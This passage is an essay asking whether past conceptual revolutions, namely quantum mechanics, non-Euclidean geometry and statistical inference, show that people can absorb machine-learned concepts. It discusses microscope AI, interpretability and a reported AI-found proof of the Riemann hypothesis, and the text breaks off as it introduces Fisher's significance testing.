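# Whether past conceptual revolutions are a fair precedent for absorbing machine-learned concepts

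## The argument from past revolutions and how to test it

A machine-learned concept is a distinction or method that a computer system acquires through training or search, without anyone programming it in. Many match concepts people already have, but others may have no human counterpart. These have drawn attention because some systems now predict or prove things that people could not. Philosophers, physicists and AI researchers disagree about whether people can learn such concepts and use them without the machine. A common argument that people can is that quantum theory, the geometry of curved space and statistical inference all went against common sense when they were new, and universities now teach them to undergraduates.

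A recent result in mathematics makes the question concrete. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Alpöge had released no paper explaining the argument in ordinary mathematical prose. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the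 minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why, although the proof on their hard disks contains the reason in some form. There are signs that they might be able to extract it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online reading guide, divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three sentences. In October, Quanta Magazine reported in *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker statement. However, having an outline of a proof is still some way short of knowing why the theorem is true.

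### Microscope AI

One proposal in AI safety depends directly on the answer. Chris Olah, a researcher in interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), suggested that people could use machine learning as a microscope. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) illustrates the idea with Google Translate. Someone who uses it in the ordinary way gets a translated sentence, while a microscope would give its user access to the linguistic knowledge implicit in the system.

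Hubinger later reduced the proposal to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it performs no optimization, meaning that it only predicts and does not search for ways to bring something about. They then use the same tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and people use that knowledge to make decisions. The advantage is that no artificial agent acts in the world, but people have to understand whatever the model contributes before they can use it. Hubinger's largest doubt was therefore whether better human understanding, without agents, would suffice for the work that people want advanced AI to do. He thought it might for a small number of weighty decisions, but not for fine motor control or for decisions too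 numerous and minor to pay a person to make. Olah himself considered microscopes unlikely to compete with agents, and he also expected the concepts inside very capable models to become alien to people.

There are small-scale examples of microscope AI. In *Life Sciences*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes examining the inner workings of a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Its researchers found that the model's decisions depended mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments, and they used this finding to build a simpler, human-readable classifier that also worked on an independent group of patients. This is the kind of result that proponents of microscope AI hoped for. But biologists could already name and measure the length of a DNA fragment, so they had to learn only a new connection between familiar things. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) makes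 a similar observation about a small network that researchers trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock) and then took apart. Only people who already knew the relevant mathematics could understand how the network worked. Neither case is much evidence about whether people can learn a concept they do not yet have.

Microscope AI concerns concepts in a network's internals, where they exist as patterns of activity. A machine-learned concept can also appear in a system's output, for instance as a lemma in a proof or a plan in a game, which presents different obstacles. With internals, the first difficulty is finding the concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes identifying a pattern experimentally (where it occurs, and how altering it changes the model's behaviour) from saying what it means, and a researcher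 could do the first but not the second. Output is at least in a notation that people share. People can read the Riemann proof without looking inside Claude, because it is written in Lean, a human invention, and every line has a definite meaning. But they may have no indication of which lines contain the main idea.

### The argument in premises

The historical argument, or argument from precedent, runs as follows.

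1. Quantum theory, curved geometry and statistical inference were foreign to common sense when they first appeared.
2. People nevertheless came to use, understand and teach them, without any change in the human brain.
3. Machine-learned concepts are likewise foreign to common sense.
4. Therefore people can come to use, understand and teach machine-learned concepts too.

The argument from precedent is an argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard form: two things are alike in known respects and the first has a further feature, so the second has it too. The conclusion can be false even when the premises are true. The entry also distinguishes analogies that show only that an idea deserves investigation from those that make it probable to some degree. The argument from precedent quite easily does the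 first, but anyone who plans to rely on microscope AI needs it to do the second.

The best general defence of the argument from past revolutions comes from Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*. They respond to "new mysterians" such as Noam Chomsky and Colin McGinn, who hold that evolution has left the human mind permanently closed to some truths about the world. Boudry and his co-authors reply that this claim confuses limits on two kinds of understanding. People have representational access to something when they possess an accurate theory of it, and imaginative understanding when they also grasp that theory intuitively. For example, mathematicians can count the faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, and derive its symmetries, but it is doubtful that any of them can picture one. Quantum mechanics is the standard example from physics. Bafflement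 at a subject is therefore poor evidence that people cannot form an accurate theory of it.

Boudry and colleagues draw a second distinction, between bare brains and scaffolded ones. No climate scientist could model the atmosphere unaided, but writing, mathematics, computers and colleagues extend what one person can do. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago and finding a species whose brains had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The visitors might well have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, and they would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues derive an "optimistic meta-induction" from cases like this. Theories that once seemed incomprehensible have tended to become more intuitive with exposure, so today's may too. And since aids to thought can be combined with no obvious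 limit, they argue that the pessimist has to show that no possible combination would bring people closer to a solution.

No pessimist is likely to meet that demand, but it is less clear how much follows. If computers count as scaffolding, so does a trained network, and people then have representational access to whatever it models accurately simply by owning it. That would make the conclusion true but of little help to anyone who wants to know why the Riemann hypothesis holds. The absence of an impossibility proof also doesn't show how long learning would take. The authors expect the limits of understanding to resemble a swamp, in which each step takes more effort, and they allow that a time may come when nobody can grasp certain theories. As an answer to the pure question about human limits, this is more encouraging than an absolute limit, but the difference may matter little to someone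 who must decide this year whether to trust a model's advice. The sample may also be biased, since an induction over famous theories leaves out the ones that people failed to absorb and forgot.

### Two reasons for doubt

The physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, denies that the effort to absorb machine-learned concepts will succeed and doubts that it matters. His example is the identification of top quarks, unstable particles that physicists recognise by the debris of their decay. The traditional method looks for features that physicists choose using theory, such as evidence of a W boson (another particle) in the debris. A neural network trained on simulated collisions without this guidance does significantly better. Physicists can extract a few simple quantities from the network and interpret them, but the network always outperforms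 those quantities alone. Schwartz attributes the network's power to what these quantities leave out, and he expects that part to grow. He adds that symmetry and good notation, which physicists prize, are aids to human thinking. Electromagnetic fields behave the same whether or not anyone knows about relativity. A machine may not need such aids and may rely on concepts that people will never understand.

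Golubeva (2022) replied within weeks, in *On interpretability in AI*, that she disagreed as strongly as possible, both about whether interpretability is achievable and about whether science can do without it. *Explainable AI* (2026) takes a middle position, holding that extracting a model's abstractions lets people use part of what it has learned. Schwartz's own example is consistent with that, but leaves open what the rest consists of. The rest could be a powerful concept that physicists lack, or it could equally be thousands of small corrections, each intelligible but not worth anyone's time to learn. The difference in accuracy does not show which it is, and only the first would be a failure of human comprehension in the sense Schwartz intends.

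In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter focuses on the output of AI systems rather than their internals. He fears that these systems will produce correct science in concepts that do not map onto human ones, and that discoveries will be lost in more material than any institution can work through. He agrees with the optimists that germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics replaced older frameworks, but each replacement took generations, and he thinks AI could compress the process to years or months. On this reading, the precedent supports the pessimist, because the past successes depended on time that may no longer be available. Carter does not measure how fast new concepts are arriving, so the compression remains a conjecture. He proposes a "translation layer" of systems dedicated to explaining machine findings to human researchers. If such systems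 work, they would speed up learning as well as discovery.

### What would count as absorbing a concept

These authors disagree partly because they use "understand" in different senses. It helps to measure absorption, the process by which people take up a concept, in three ways.

The first is use, the ability to apply a concept correctly to new cases. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adopts this standard when it reserves the label "ultra-strong" for a machine learner that communicates what it has learned in a form that measurably improves human performance. This standard has the advantage of being testable by experiment.

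Understanding a concept also requires being able to say why it works and to extend it. People can use something for decades without understanding it in this sense. Carter points out that millions of people have taken metformin, a diabetes drug, over some 70 years, while its mechanism remains only partly explained. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes how, in such cases, scientists may hold a theory that predicts accurately and still be unable to argue about it, build on it or tell when it will fail. Understanding in this sense does not require a mental picture, so a mathematician who cannot visualise a tesseract may still understand it.

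A concept has spread when enough people use and teach it for it to outlast its originators. In mathematics this takes deliberate work. Terence Tao, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), urges his colleagues to give less credit for proving a result first and more for digesting it, which includes finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and would withhold the word "proof" from anything that people cannot share and gain insight from. Their definition does not make the Riemann hypothesis any less settled, but it describes fairly well the kind of proof mathematicians are still waiting for.

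### Four tests for the analogy

Counting resemblances between past revolutions and machine-learned concepts will not show whether people can absorb those concepts. In the Stanford entry's example, "has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, yet nobody would infer that congruent line segments do too. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed that the features shared in a good analogy must have helped to cause the outcome in the first case, and that none of the essential features may be known to be absent from the second. Her causal condition is too strict as a general rule, since it would exclude analogies within mathematics, but it suits an argument about how people came to learn something. The resemblance named in the third premise is that the earlier theories and machine-learned concepts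 are both foreign to common sense. That foreignness was an obstacle that people overcame in learning the earlier theories, so it cannot be what made them learnable.

Four features are better candidates, and each gives a test to put to every case.

- Origin asks who or what made the concept. Every past revolution started with a human being, so at least one person could grasp the new concept from the outset, and nothing guarantees this for a concept that emerged in training.
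- Statement asks whether the concept has a short explicit form that comes with reasons. Past theories reached students as equations and arguments, whereas a distinction spread across a network's activity may have no short description.
- Size asks how much a learner must take in at once. A course can divide quantum theory into lessons that make sense one at a time, and a proof of 17 million lines may not divide so conveniently.
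- Pace compares the arrival of new concepts with the speed of teaching. If concepts arrive faster than people can teach them, even learnable ones will pile up unlearned.

In discussing origin, Pierucci and colleagues separate two kinds of ideas. The first are those that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once they see them. The second, if they exist, involve distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Only the second kind would defeat the argument from precedent outright.

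The same authors give a mathematical reason for taking the statement test seriously. They treat each possible internal state of a network as a point, and each possible distinction as a set of points. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many sets, by Cantor's theorem, but only countably many finite descriptions in any language, so some distinctions have no description. Real networks have finitely many states, say *N*, and therefore 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible distinctions. Each can be described in principle, though often the description would be far too long to use. The argument is limited because nearly all of these sets are arbitrary and play no role in what the network computes. The authors accept that whether trained models rely on any distinction that resists brief description is an empirical question.

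Applying the tests to history requires care, because a feature can be present in every success without contributing to it. If quantum theory, curved geometry and statistics all had short statements, that would not be enough to show that brevity made them learnable. We would also need evidence that it made a difference, such as physicists struggling with a theory until someone found a better formulation. Human theories that failed to spread are useful for the same reason, since their human origin was not enough and their failure can help identify what else a concept needs.

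## Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at the atomic scale, is the optimist's strongest case. It departs further from common sense than relativity does. Boudry and colleagues point out that someone learning about curved space-time can still use the classical picture, in which an object has a definite position and speed, whereas a quantum state gives only probabilities for what a measurement will find. Yet a standard textbook appeared within five years of the notoriously obscure first paper, and physics students have learned the theory ever since.

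### From Planck to von Neumann

The usual chronology begins in 1900, when Max Planck explained the light that hot bodies give off with a new formula. Physicists later derived this formula by treating energy as discrete amounts, or quanta, but most historians no longer think Planck quantized anything that year, as the historian Ryan Dahn notes in Physics Today's *Demythologizing quantum history* (2025). In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits and that the atom emits light when an electron jumps between them. His model gave the right spectrum (the set of colours an element emits) for hydrogen, but it failed for everything heavier than ionized helium. In 1924 physicists still had no theory from which they could derive Bohr's rules.

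Werner Heisenberg, then 23, submitted the paper that changed this on 29 July 1925. He was so unsure of it that he left Max Born, a senior colleague at Göttingen, to decide whether it was worth publishing. The paper is only 15 pages long, but one historian's explanation of it runs to 52. The physicist Steven Weinberg said he had never understood the motivation for its mathematical steps and called it "pure magic". Born and his former student Pascual Jordan saw that Heisenberg's awkward calculations were multiplications of matrices, arrays of numbers that mathematicians already knew how to handle but nearly all physicists, including Heisenberg, had never encountered. Their version, submitted on 27 September, is the earliest that a present-day physicist would be likely to understand, according to Physics Today. With Heisenberg, they submitted a full account on 16 November. Paul Dirac was working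 along similar lines in Cambridge, and the Royal Society received his first paper on the theory on 7 November, according to *P.A.M. Dirac and the Discovery of Quantum Mechanics* (2010).

In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published a theory that looked different from matrix mechanics. It described an electron by a wave obeying a differential equation, the kind of mathematics physicists used every day. That March he submitted an argument that the two theories were equivalent, and Carl Eckart in California independently reached the same conclusion in June. Both proofs had gaps, which John von Neumann closed over the following years. *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* (2019) dates the full mathematical form of quantum mechanics to 1927, after von Neumann had spent a winter assisting with David Hilbert's lectures on it.

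Dirac published his textbook, *The Principles of Quantum Mechanics*, in 1930, and von Neumann published *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* in 1932. In his preface, reproduced in MacTutor's *Paul Dirac's The Principles of Quantum Mechanics*, Dirac wrote that the wish for "a mental picture in space and time" belonged to a classical tradition that physics had moved on from.

### What a student has to learn

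The core of the theory fits on one page. Without the technicalities, it consists of these rules:

1. The state of a system is a vector of length 1 in an abstract space.
2. Each possible result of a measurement has a vector of its own, and the vectors for different results are at right angles to each other.
3. The probability of a result is the square of the state's component along that result's vector.
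4. After the measurement, the state is the vector of the result that occurred.
5. Between measurements, the state changes according to Schrödinger's equation.

(A further rule says how to combine two systems into one, and in general the components are complex numbers.)

The spin of a silver atom shows how the rules work. In the Stern–Gerlach experiment, a beam of silver atoms passes through an uneven magnetic field, and every atom swerves either up or down by the same amount. If the experimenter turns the magnet on its side, every atom swerves left or right. The vector for "up" is (1, 0) and the vector for "down" is (0, 1). "Right" is (1/√2, 1/√2) and "left" is (1/√2, −1/√2).

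An atom that has just gone up has a component along "right" of 1 × 1/√2 + 0 × 1/√2 = 1/√2. The square of this is 1/2, so half of such atoms go right at a sideways magnet. By rule 4, those atoms are now in the state "right". Their component along "down" is also 1/√2, so if they then pass through another upright magnet, half of them go down, even though all of them went up the first time. The sideways measurement has erased the earlier result. Sorting marbles by size does not change their colours, and nothing in everyday experience prepares a student for a case where sorting by one property changes another. The same rules give a prediction for any angle that an experimenter can check. If the second magnet is tilted by an angle θ from the first, the probability of the same result is cos²(θ/2), which is 3/4 at 60 degrees.

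Suppose the experimenter now merges the left and right beams again without recording which way any atom went. An atom that started "up" then has two routes to "down". Multiplying the components along each route gives 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2 by way of "right" and 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2 by way of "left". These add up to zero, so no atom goes down. But if the experimenter blocks the left-hand path, a quarter of the original atoms do go down. Opening the second path therefore stops atoms from going down. Physicists call the numbers 1/2 and −1/2 probability amplitudes. Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. Boudry and colleagues describe the amplitude as a concept found only in quantum mechanics and count it among the main obstacles to an intuitive grasp of the theory.

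A school pupil can do the arithmetic, but learning to apply it correctly takes longer. *Quantum mechanics curriculum in the US* (Buzzell, Barthelemy and Atherton, 2024) cites a study in which only 41% of students could sketch where the atoms land in a Stern–Gerlach experiment. It also reports that a tutorial on the experiment raised the average score of a class of 22 from 53% to 92%. The class was small and had no comparison group, but the result suggests that ordinary teaching can overcome the difficulty.

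### How the theory spread

Between 1925 and 1927 physicists published almost 200 papers that extended or applied quantum mechanics. According to figures from the historian Alexei Kojevnikov, which Howard cites in a report on a conference session, the 200 most important papers from mid-1925 to early 1927 had only 80 authors. Most of these authors were under 30, and this younger group wrote 65% of the papers.

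Readers of the papers could work on problems whose answers could be checked. Spectroscopists had precisely measured the colours of light from many elements, so a newcomer could apply the theory to an atom or molecule and compare the result with measurements. Lucy Mensing, who was in Göttingen when matrix mechanics appeared, may have been the first to apply it to two-atom molecules, in 1926.

Sceptics of the older quantum theory had already come to accept it because its answers could be checked. Navarro (2013), in *Teaching Quantum Physics in Cambridge*, describes how James Jeans, a mathematical physicist of the old school, tried for years to explain the radiation of hot bodies without quanta. He had given up by 1910, persuaded by the success of Planck's formula and by a proof that only quanta would produce it. In 1913 he defended the theory before a reluctant British audience, though he conceded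 that trying to imagine such a universe led the mind into "a state of hopeless confusion". He left the question of what the theory meant to the last chapter of his report, evidently because he thought physicists could accept the theory before anyone had an answer.

Cambridge offered a single one-term course on quantum topics in 1920–21. By 1928–29, four lecturers were teaching a total of six terms. An examination question from spring 1928 asked students to work out one of Heisenberg's matrices from Schrödinger's wave functions, using an equivalence that was two years old. One of the lecturers, George Birtwistle, did no research on the subject and taught it as Cambridge had always taught mechanics, by working through solved problems. Navarro finds none of Birtwistle's students among the physicists who later developed the theory. The course was for beginners, so this may reflect who attended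 more than how he taught, but it suggests that drill can spread the use of a theory without producing people who extend it.

Much of the knowledge travelled with people. Physics Today's *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023), a review of Kojevnikov's history, explains that so many went to Bohr's institute in Copenhagen because Denmark had been neutral in the First World War, so scientists from both sides could meet there, and because the Rockefeller Foundation paid for young Germans such as Heisenberg and Jordan to stay. American physicists complained that German journals reached them a month late, a serious handicap when the theory was changing so quickly. *Quantum mechanics as a stimulus for American theoretical physics* reports that they caught up as foundations sent young Americans to Europe, Born lectured at MIT in 1925–26, and American universities gave permanent posts to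 more than a dozen leading European theorists. CHSTM's *Alexei Kojevnikov* adds that travelling postdoctoral researchers built similar communities in the Soviet Union and India.

### The part played by a new generation

Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If he was right, absorbing a foreign concept takes decades however well people explain it. The founders of quantum mechanics were young, and the eminent Cambridge physicists J. J. Thomson and Joseph Larmor never accepted quanta in the period when the university began teaching the subject, which seems to support him. But Birtwistle was 47 when he gave his first course on it. Young researchers on temporary fellowships were also freer than professors to change topic, so their share of the papers doesn't show that older physicists rejected the theory.

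The best quantitative evidence on Planck's remark comes from the life sciences. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared these scientists' subfields with similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and outsiders who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier work, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They appear to have stayed out earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a living leader, not because the leader kept them out by controlling grants or journals.

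An eminent scientist can therefore hold back new approaches for years. But the study concerns routine progress in biomedicine, and it measures who publishes in a field, not who accepts an idea. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research found little support for the belief that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. They suggest that scientists lose too much by ignoring such an idea once it has proved successful. Quantum mechanics fits this suggestion better than it fits Planck's remark, since it appeared in examination papers in under three years, too soon for a generation to have died out.

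### Agreement on the results but not on their meaning

If use and spread are the measures, people have absorbed quantum mechanics completely. Engineers rely on it to design computer chips and medical scanners, and physicists everywhere make the same calculations with it. Understanding is harder to judge, because physicists disagree about what the theory implies about the world.

In 2025 the journal Nature emailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, and also invited people at a centenary meeting to take it. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints the results, based on more than 1,100 replies. Fewer than one in ten of those invited responded, and people with strong views may have been the most likely to reply. Respondents favoured the following interpretations.

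| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Properties have no definite value until someone measures them | 36% |
| Epistemic | The quantum state represents information, not a physical thing | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the universe | 15% |
| Pilot wave | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
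| Spontaneous collapse | States settle on a definite value by themselves from time to time | 4% |
| Relational | States describe relations between systems, not the systems themselves | 4% |

Only 24% thought their favoured interpretation was correct, while the others regarded it as adequate or as useful in some circumstances. On the wave function, which is Schrödinger's form of the state vector, 36% said it represents something real and 47% said it is merely a useful tool. The survey also asked about an electron that meets a screen with two slits, much like the silver atom with two routes. Asked whether an unobserved electron passes through both slits, 31% said yes, 14% said no and 48% considered the question meaningless. All three groups would predict the same pattern on the detector.

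A century of teaching has made the calculations of quantum mechanics routine, but physicists still disagree about what they describe. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) compared answers by career stage and found the same diversity of views in every generation.

Physicists might still have an intuition for the theory, though this is disputed. The biologist Richard Dawkins said that physics had gone beyond human intuition because people evolved to deal with things of medium size and speed. Emanuel Derman, a former particle physicist, called this a fallacy. He argued that everything people learn about electrons reaches them through detectors with pointers of human size, and that they understand electrons "with amazing intuition", better than anyone understands anything else. As evidence he listed lasers, PET scans and electron microscopes. These devices show that people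 have an accurate theory, or representational access, but someone could design a laser by careful calculation without any intuition for electrons.

Boudry and colleagues make a more modest claim and support it better. A beginner has to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, but an expert can make rough estimates and often senses that an answer is wrong before being able to say why. They think this intuition comes from analogies with things physicists already know, particularly vectors and ordinary waves, and that the usual formulation prevails partly because it offers so many of them. Other formulations give the same predictions but suggest different analogies. They also think that even experienced teachers may never grasp quantum mechanics completely, though their imaginative understanding keeps improving. Boudry and colleagues describe this expertise but don't measure it. A direct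 test would be to have physicists predict the outcome of unfamiliar experiments without calculating, and neither they nor Derman report one.

Quantum mechanics is therefore a strong precedent for learning to use and extend unfamiliar concepts, and a weaker one for understanding why they work. Physicists can explain why a result follows from the rules, and they have extended the rules to new particles and to quantum computers, but they do not agree on why the rules hold. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a prediction, but someone who wants to learn what the world is like still has no agreed answer.

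### The four tests

Quantum mechanics had human authors, but this helped less than one might expect. Heisenberg did not recognise the mathematics in his own paper. Having a human author helped mainly because Born could work with him, and within four months the two of them and Jordan had written a full account. A machine that could answer questions about its own findings might help in the same way.

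The test of statement gives the clearest result. Heisenberg's paper and Born and Jordan's appeared two months apart with much the same physical content, but the second put it in a form physicists could readily learn and build on. This is good evidence that the formulation contributed to the theory's success rather than merely accompanying it. Heisenberg's paper was also short, so brevity alone was not enough. The theory needed a notation with known rules, and mathematicians happened to have already developed one.

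The amount of quantum mechanics a physics student has to learn is demanding but manageable. Buzzell and colleagues found that all 188 research-oriented American universities they examined require physics students to take at least one course with quantum content, and 92% require two. At the 56 with sufficiently detailed syllabuses, students spent an average of 63.5 classroom hours on it. If they study for two or three hours per hour of class, as universities commonly advise, the total is between 190 and 250 hours, on top of the calculus they need beforehand. They can also learn the theory in pieces, since they can understand the example of the silver atom before they have met Schrödinger's equation.

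Teaching only just kept up with quantum theory in the 1920s. Birtwistle hurried his first textbook into print in 1926 because the subject was changing so fast, and its final pages mention Heisenberg's new scheme, which was about to make the book's methods obsolete. In 1928 a reviewer found that his second textbook accurately summarized nearly everything published up to the previous summer, but Birtwistle's obituarist thought it read like a set of isolated sketches. After that the basic rules stopped changing. Students today learn essentially the rules von Neumann set out in 1932, so teachers have had more than ninety years to improve their lessons on a single theory, and physicists have never had to absorb several theories of this kind at once.

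## Non-Euclidean geometry and statistical inference

Physicists took up quantum mechanics within about five years. The other two successes cited in the argument from precedent took longer. Mathematicians ignored non-Euclidean geometry for more than thirty years, then accepted it in about five. Psychologists made significance testing their standard form of statistical inference in the 1940s and 1950s, but most of those surveyed about it have misread its results.

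### A single changed axiom

Euclid derived his geometry from a handful of assumptions, one of which concerns parallel lines. In its usual modern form, this parallel postulate states that if a point lies off a line, exactly one line through the point never meets that line. Mathematicians found the postulate less obvious than Euclid's other assumptions and spent some two thousand years trying to prove it from them. Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor at Kazan in Russia, and János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, worked independently. Both kept the other assumptions and replaced the postulate with its negation, as *On Klein's So-called Non-Euclidean geometry* (2014) explains. The other assumptions already guarantee at least one parallel through the point, so the negation means that there is more than one.

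With this one change, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, and the shortfall is proportional to the triangle's area. Two triangles with the same angles must therefore be the same size, so an accurate scale model of a building would be impossible. Lobachevsky and Bolyai derived many results like these without meeting a contradiction, but a sceptical reader could still suspect that further derivations would lead to one.

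Few people read the work on non-Euclidean geometry that Lobachevsky published in 1829 and Bolyai in 1832. According to *Hyperbolic Geometry and Distance Functions on Discrete Groups* (2007), Lobachevsky's paper appeared in a very obscure journal and received bad reviews, and mathematicians regarded it as incomprehensible. Bolyai lived far from the centres of European mathematics. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the most eminent mathematician of the time, approved of both men's work but praised it only in letters to friends. According to *Notes on Bolyai's 'Appendix'* (2023), neither man gained recognition in his lifetime, and interest revived only when Gauss's correspondence appeared in print. Arthur Cayley published a commentary on Lobachevsky in 1865, and translations into several languages followed in the next two years. By 1870 geometers all over Europe knew the theory, and universities offered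 courses on it from the 1890s.

### Beltrami's disc

The Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami learned about the new geometry in 1866 from French translations by Jules Hoüel. Two years later he published a model of it. In mathematics, a model is a way of reading a theory's words so that its axioms become true statements about something else. Beltrami used the inside of an ordinary circle on an ordinary Euclidean plane, and gave the words these meanings:

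| In the new geometry | In the disc |
|---|---|
| Point | A point inside the circle (points on the rim do not count) |
| Line | A chord, meaning a straight segment from rim to rim, without its ends |
| Lines that never meet | Chords that do not cross inside the circle |
| Distance | A length given by a special formula, which grows without limit towards the rim |

(Angles also need a new definition, because the disc distorts them.)

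Any two points inside the circle lie on exactly one chord, just as any two points in Euclid's plane lie on exactly one line. Two chords cross at most once. The parallel postulate can be tested in a circle of radius 1, using the horizontal diameter and the point half a unit above the centre. A chord through that point with nonzero slope *m*, if extended, would cross the line of the diameter at a distance of 1/(2|*m*|) from the centre. If the slope is between −1/2 and 1/2, this distance is at least 1, so the crossing would fall on the rim or outside the circle, where the model has no points. Infinitely many chords through the point therefore never meet the diameter, and the parallel postulate is false in the disc.

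A chord of the disc can serve as a line, which in Euclid's geometry goes on for ever, because the formula for distance in the disc makes the chord infinitely long. The distance from the centre to a point at a fraction *r* of the radius is ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)). If a walker's first step from the centre leads halfway to the rim, a second step of equal length by this formula leads to 4/5 of the radius, a third to 13/14 and a fourth to 40/41. The walker never reaches the rim, however many steps they take.

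Suppose somebody derives a contradiction from the axioms of the new geometry. Anyone can rewrite the derivation by replacing "line" with "chord" and making the other substitutions. Each axiom then becomes a fact about the disc that Euclid's geometry can prove, and each step remains valid because logic doesn't depend on what "line" refers to. The result is a contradiction within Euclid's own geometry. Anyone who trusts that Euclid's geometry is consistent therefore has equally good reason to trust that Lobachevsky and Bolyai's is too. The model also explains why every attempt to prove the parallel postulate from the other axioms had failed. Such a proof would also apply to chords, but the postulate is false for chords.

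### How much the translation contributed

*A Survey of the Development of Geometry up to 1870* (2014) credits Beltrami's paper, together with one that Felix Klein published in 1871, with the last step towards accepting non-Euclidean geometry as part of ordinary mathematics. The geometry had the same axioms and theorems in 1868 as in 1829. Beltrami translated it into terms that every mathematician already knew, after which the main objection to it no longer held.

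Gauss's letters and Hoüel's translations came before Beltrami's model, and without them Beltrami might never have heard of non-Euclidean geometry. They explain why mathematicians began to read Lobachevsky, but a recommendation from Gauss could not show that the theory was consistent. These events fell so close together that nobody can measure their effects separately. The most plausible account is that Gauss's reputation led mathematicians to consider the theory and Beltrami's model then settled whether it made sense.

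Lobachevsky had come close to both parts of Beltrami's achievement. *On Lobachevsky's trigonometric formulae* (2013) reports that he remarked in 1829 that a contradiction in his geometry would carry over to Euclid's. He also had a model, but in the opposite direction to Beltrami's. *Did Lobachevsky Have A Model Of His "imaginary Geometry"?* (2010) describes how he found a copy of Euclid's plane inside his own non-Euclidean space. This can reassure only a reader who already accepts the new space, whereas Beltrami started from the Euclidean geometry that sceptics believed.

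A familiar example also has no effect until somebody sees what it is an example of. On a globe, the natural counterparts of straight lines are great circles such as the equator, and any two of them meet, so there are no parallels. Geometers had studied the sphere for centuries, but nobody recognised its geometry as non-Euclidean until the middle of the nineteenth century, a delay that *Pseudospheres in geometry and physics* describes as surprising.

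### Translating a machine-learned concept

Beltrami translated a geometry he had not invented, and both its inventors had died by the time he published. This is encouraging for machine-learned concepts, because the translator need not share the originator's way of thinking. The translator could be a mathematician who has read the machine's output, or another machine of the kind Carter has in mind for his translation layer. But a machine-learned concept may lack some of the things that made Beltrami's task possible.

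Lobachevsky had written out his axioms and theorems before anyone tried to find a model for them, so the search began with an explicit theory. A proof in Lean also provides an explicit starting point, but a pattern of activity inside a network does not.

The translation was also short. "Chord" simply replaces "line", so a translated proof is about as long as the original. A machine-learned concept is easy to translate into familiar terms if length doesn't matter, because every trained network can be completely described as a long series of additions and multiplications. But that description doesn't help someone who wants to know what the network has learned, because no single familiar idea corresponds to any single concept the network has learned. Similarly, every term in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis leads back to definitions that mathematicians know. A useful translation would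 have to match the main ideas of the proof, and there would have to be few enough of them for a person to keep in mind.

As with Lobachevsky, a translation in one direction does not guarantee one in the other. A language model that has learned to use human words correctly must have some internal counterpart for many human concepts, but it does not follow that the machine's own distinctions have counterparts in human language. Beltrami was fortunate that Euclid's geometry already contained an object with exactly the right structure. If a machine-learned concept belongs to the second kind that Pierucci and colleagues describe, for which people have no adequate concept, there may be no such object.

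### Two theories of testing

Statistical inference is the practice of drawing conclusions about a population from a sample of it. Its most widely used method, significance testing, owes its modern form to Ronald Fisher, a statistician at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England from 1919 to 1933. Fisher had to interpret experiments on, for example, a new fertilizer. Some plots yield more than others by chance, so a better harvest on the fertilized plots may not be due to the fertilizer.

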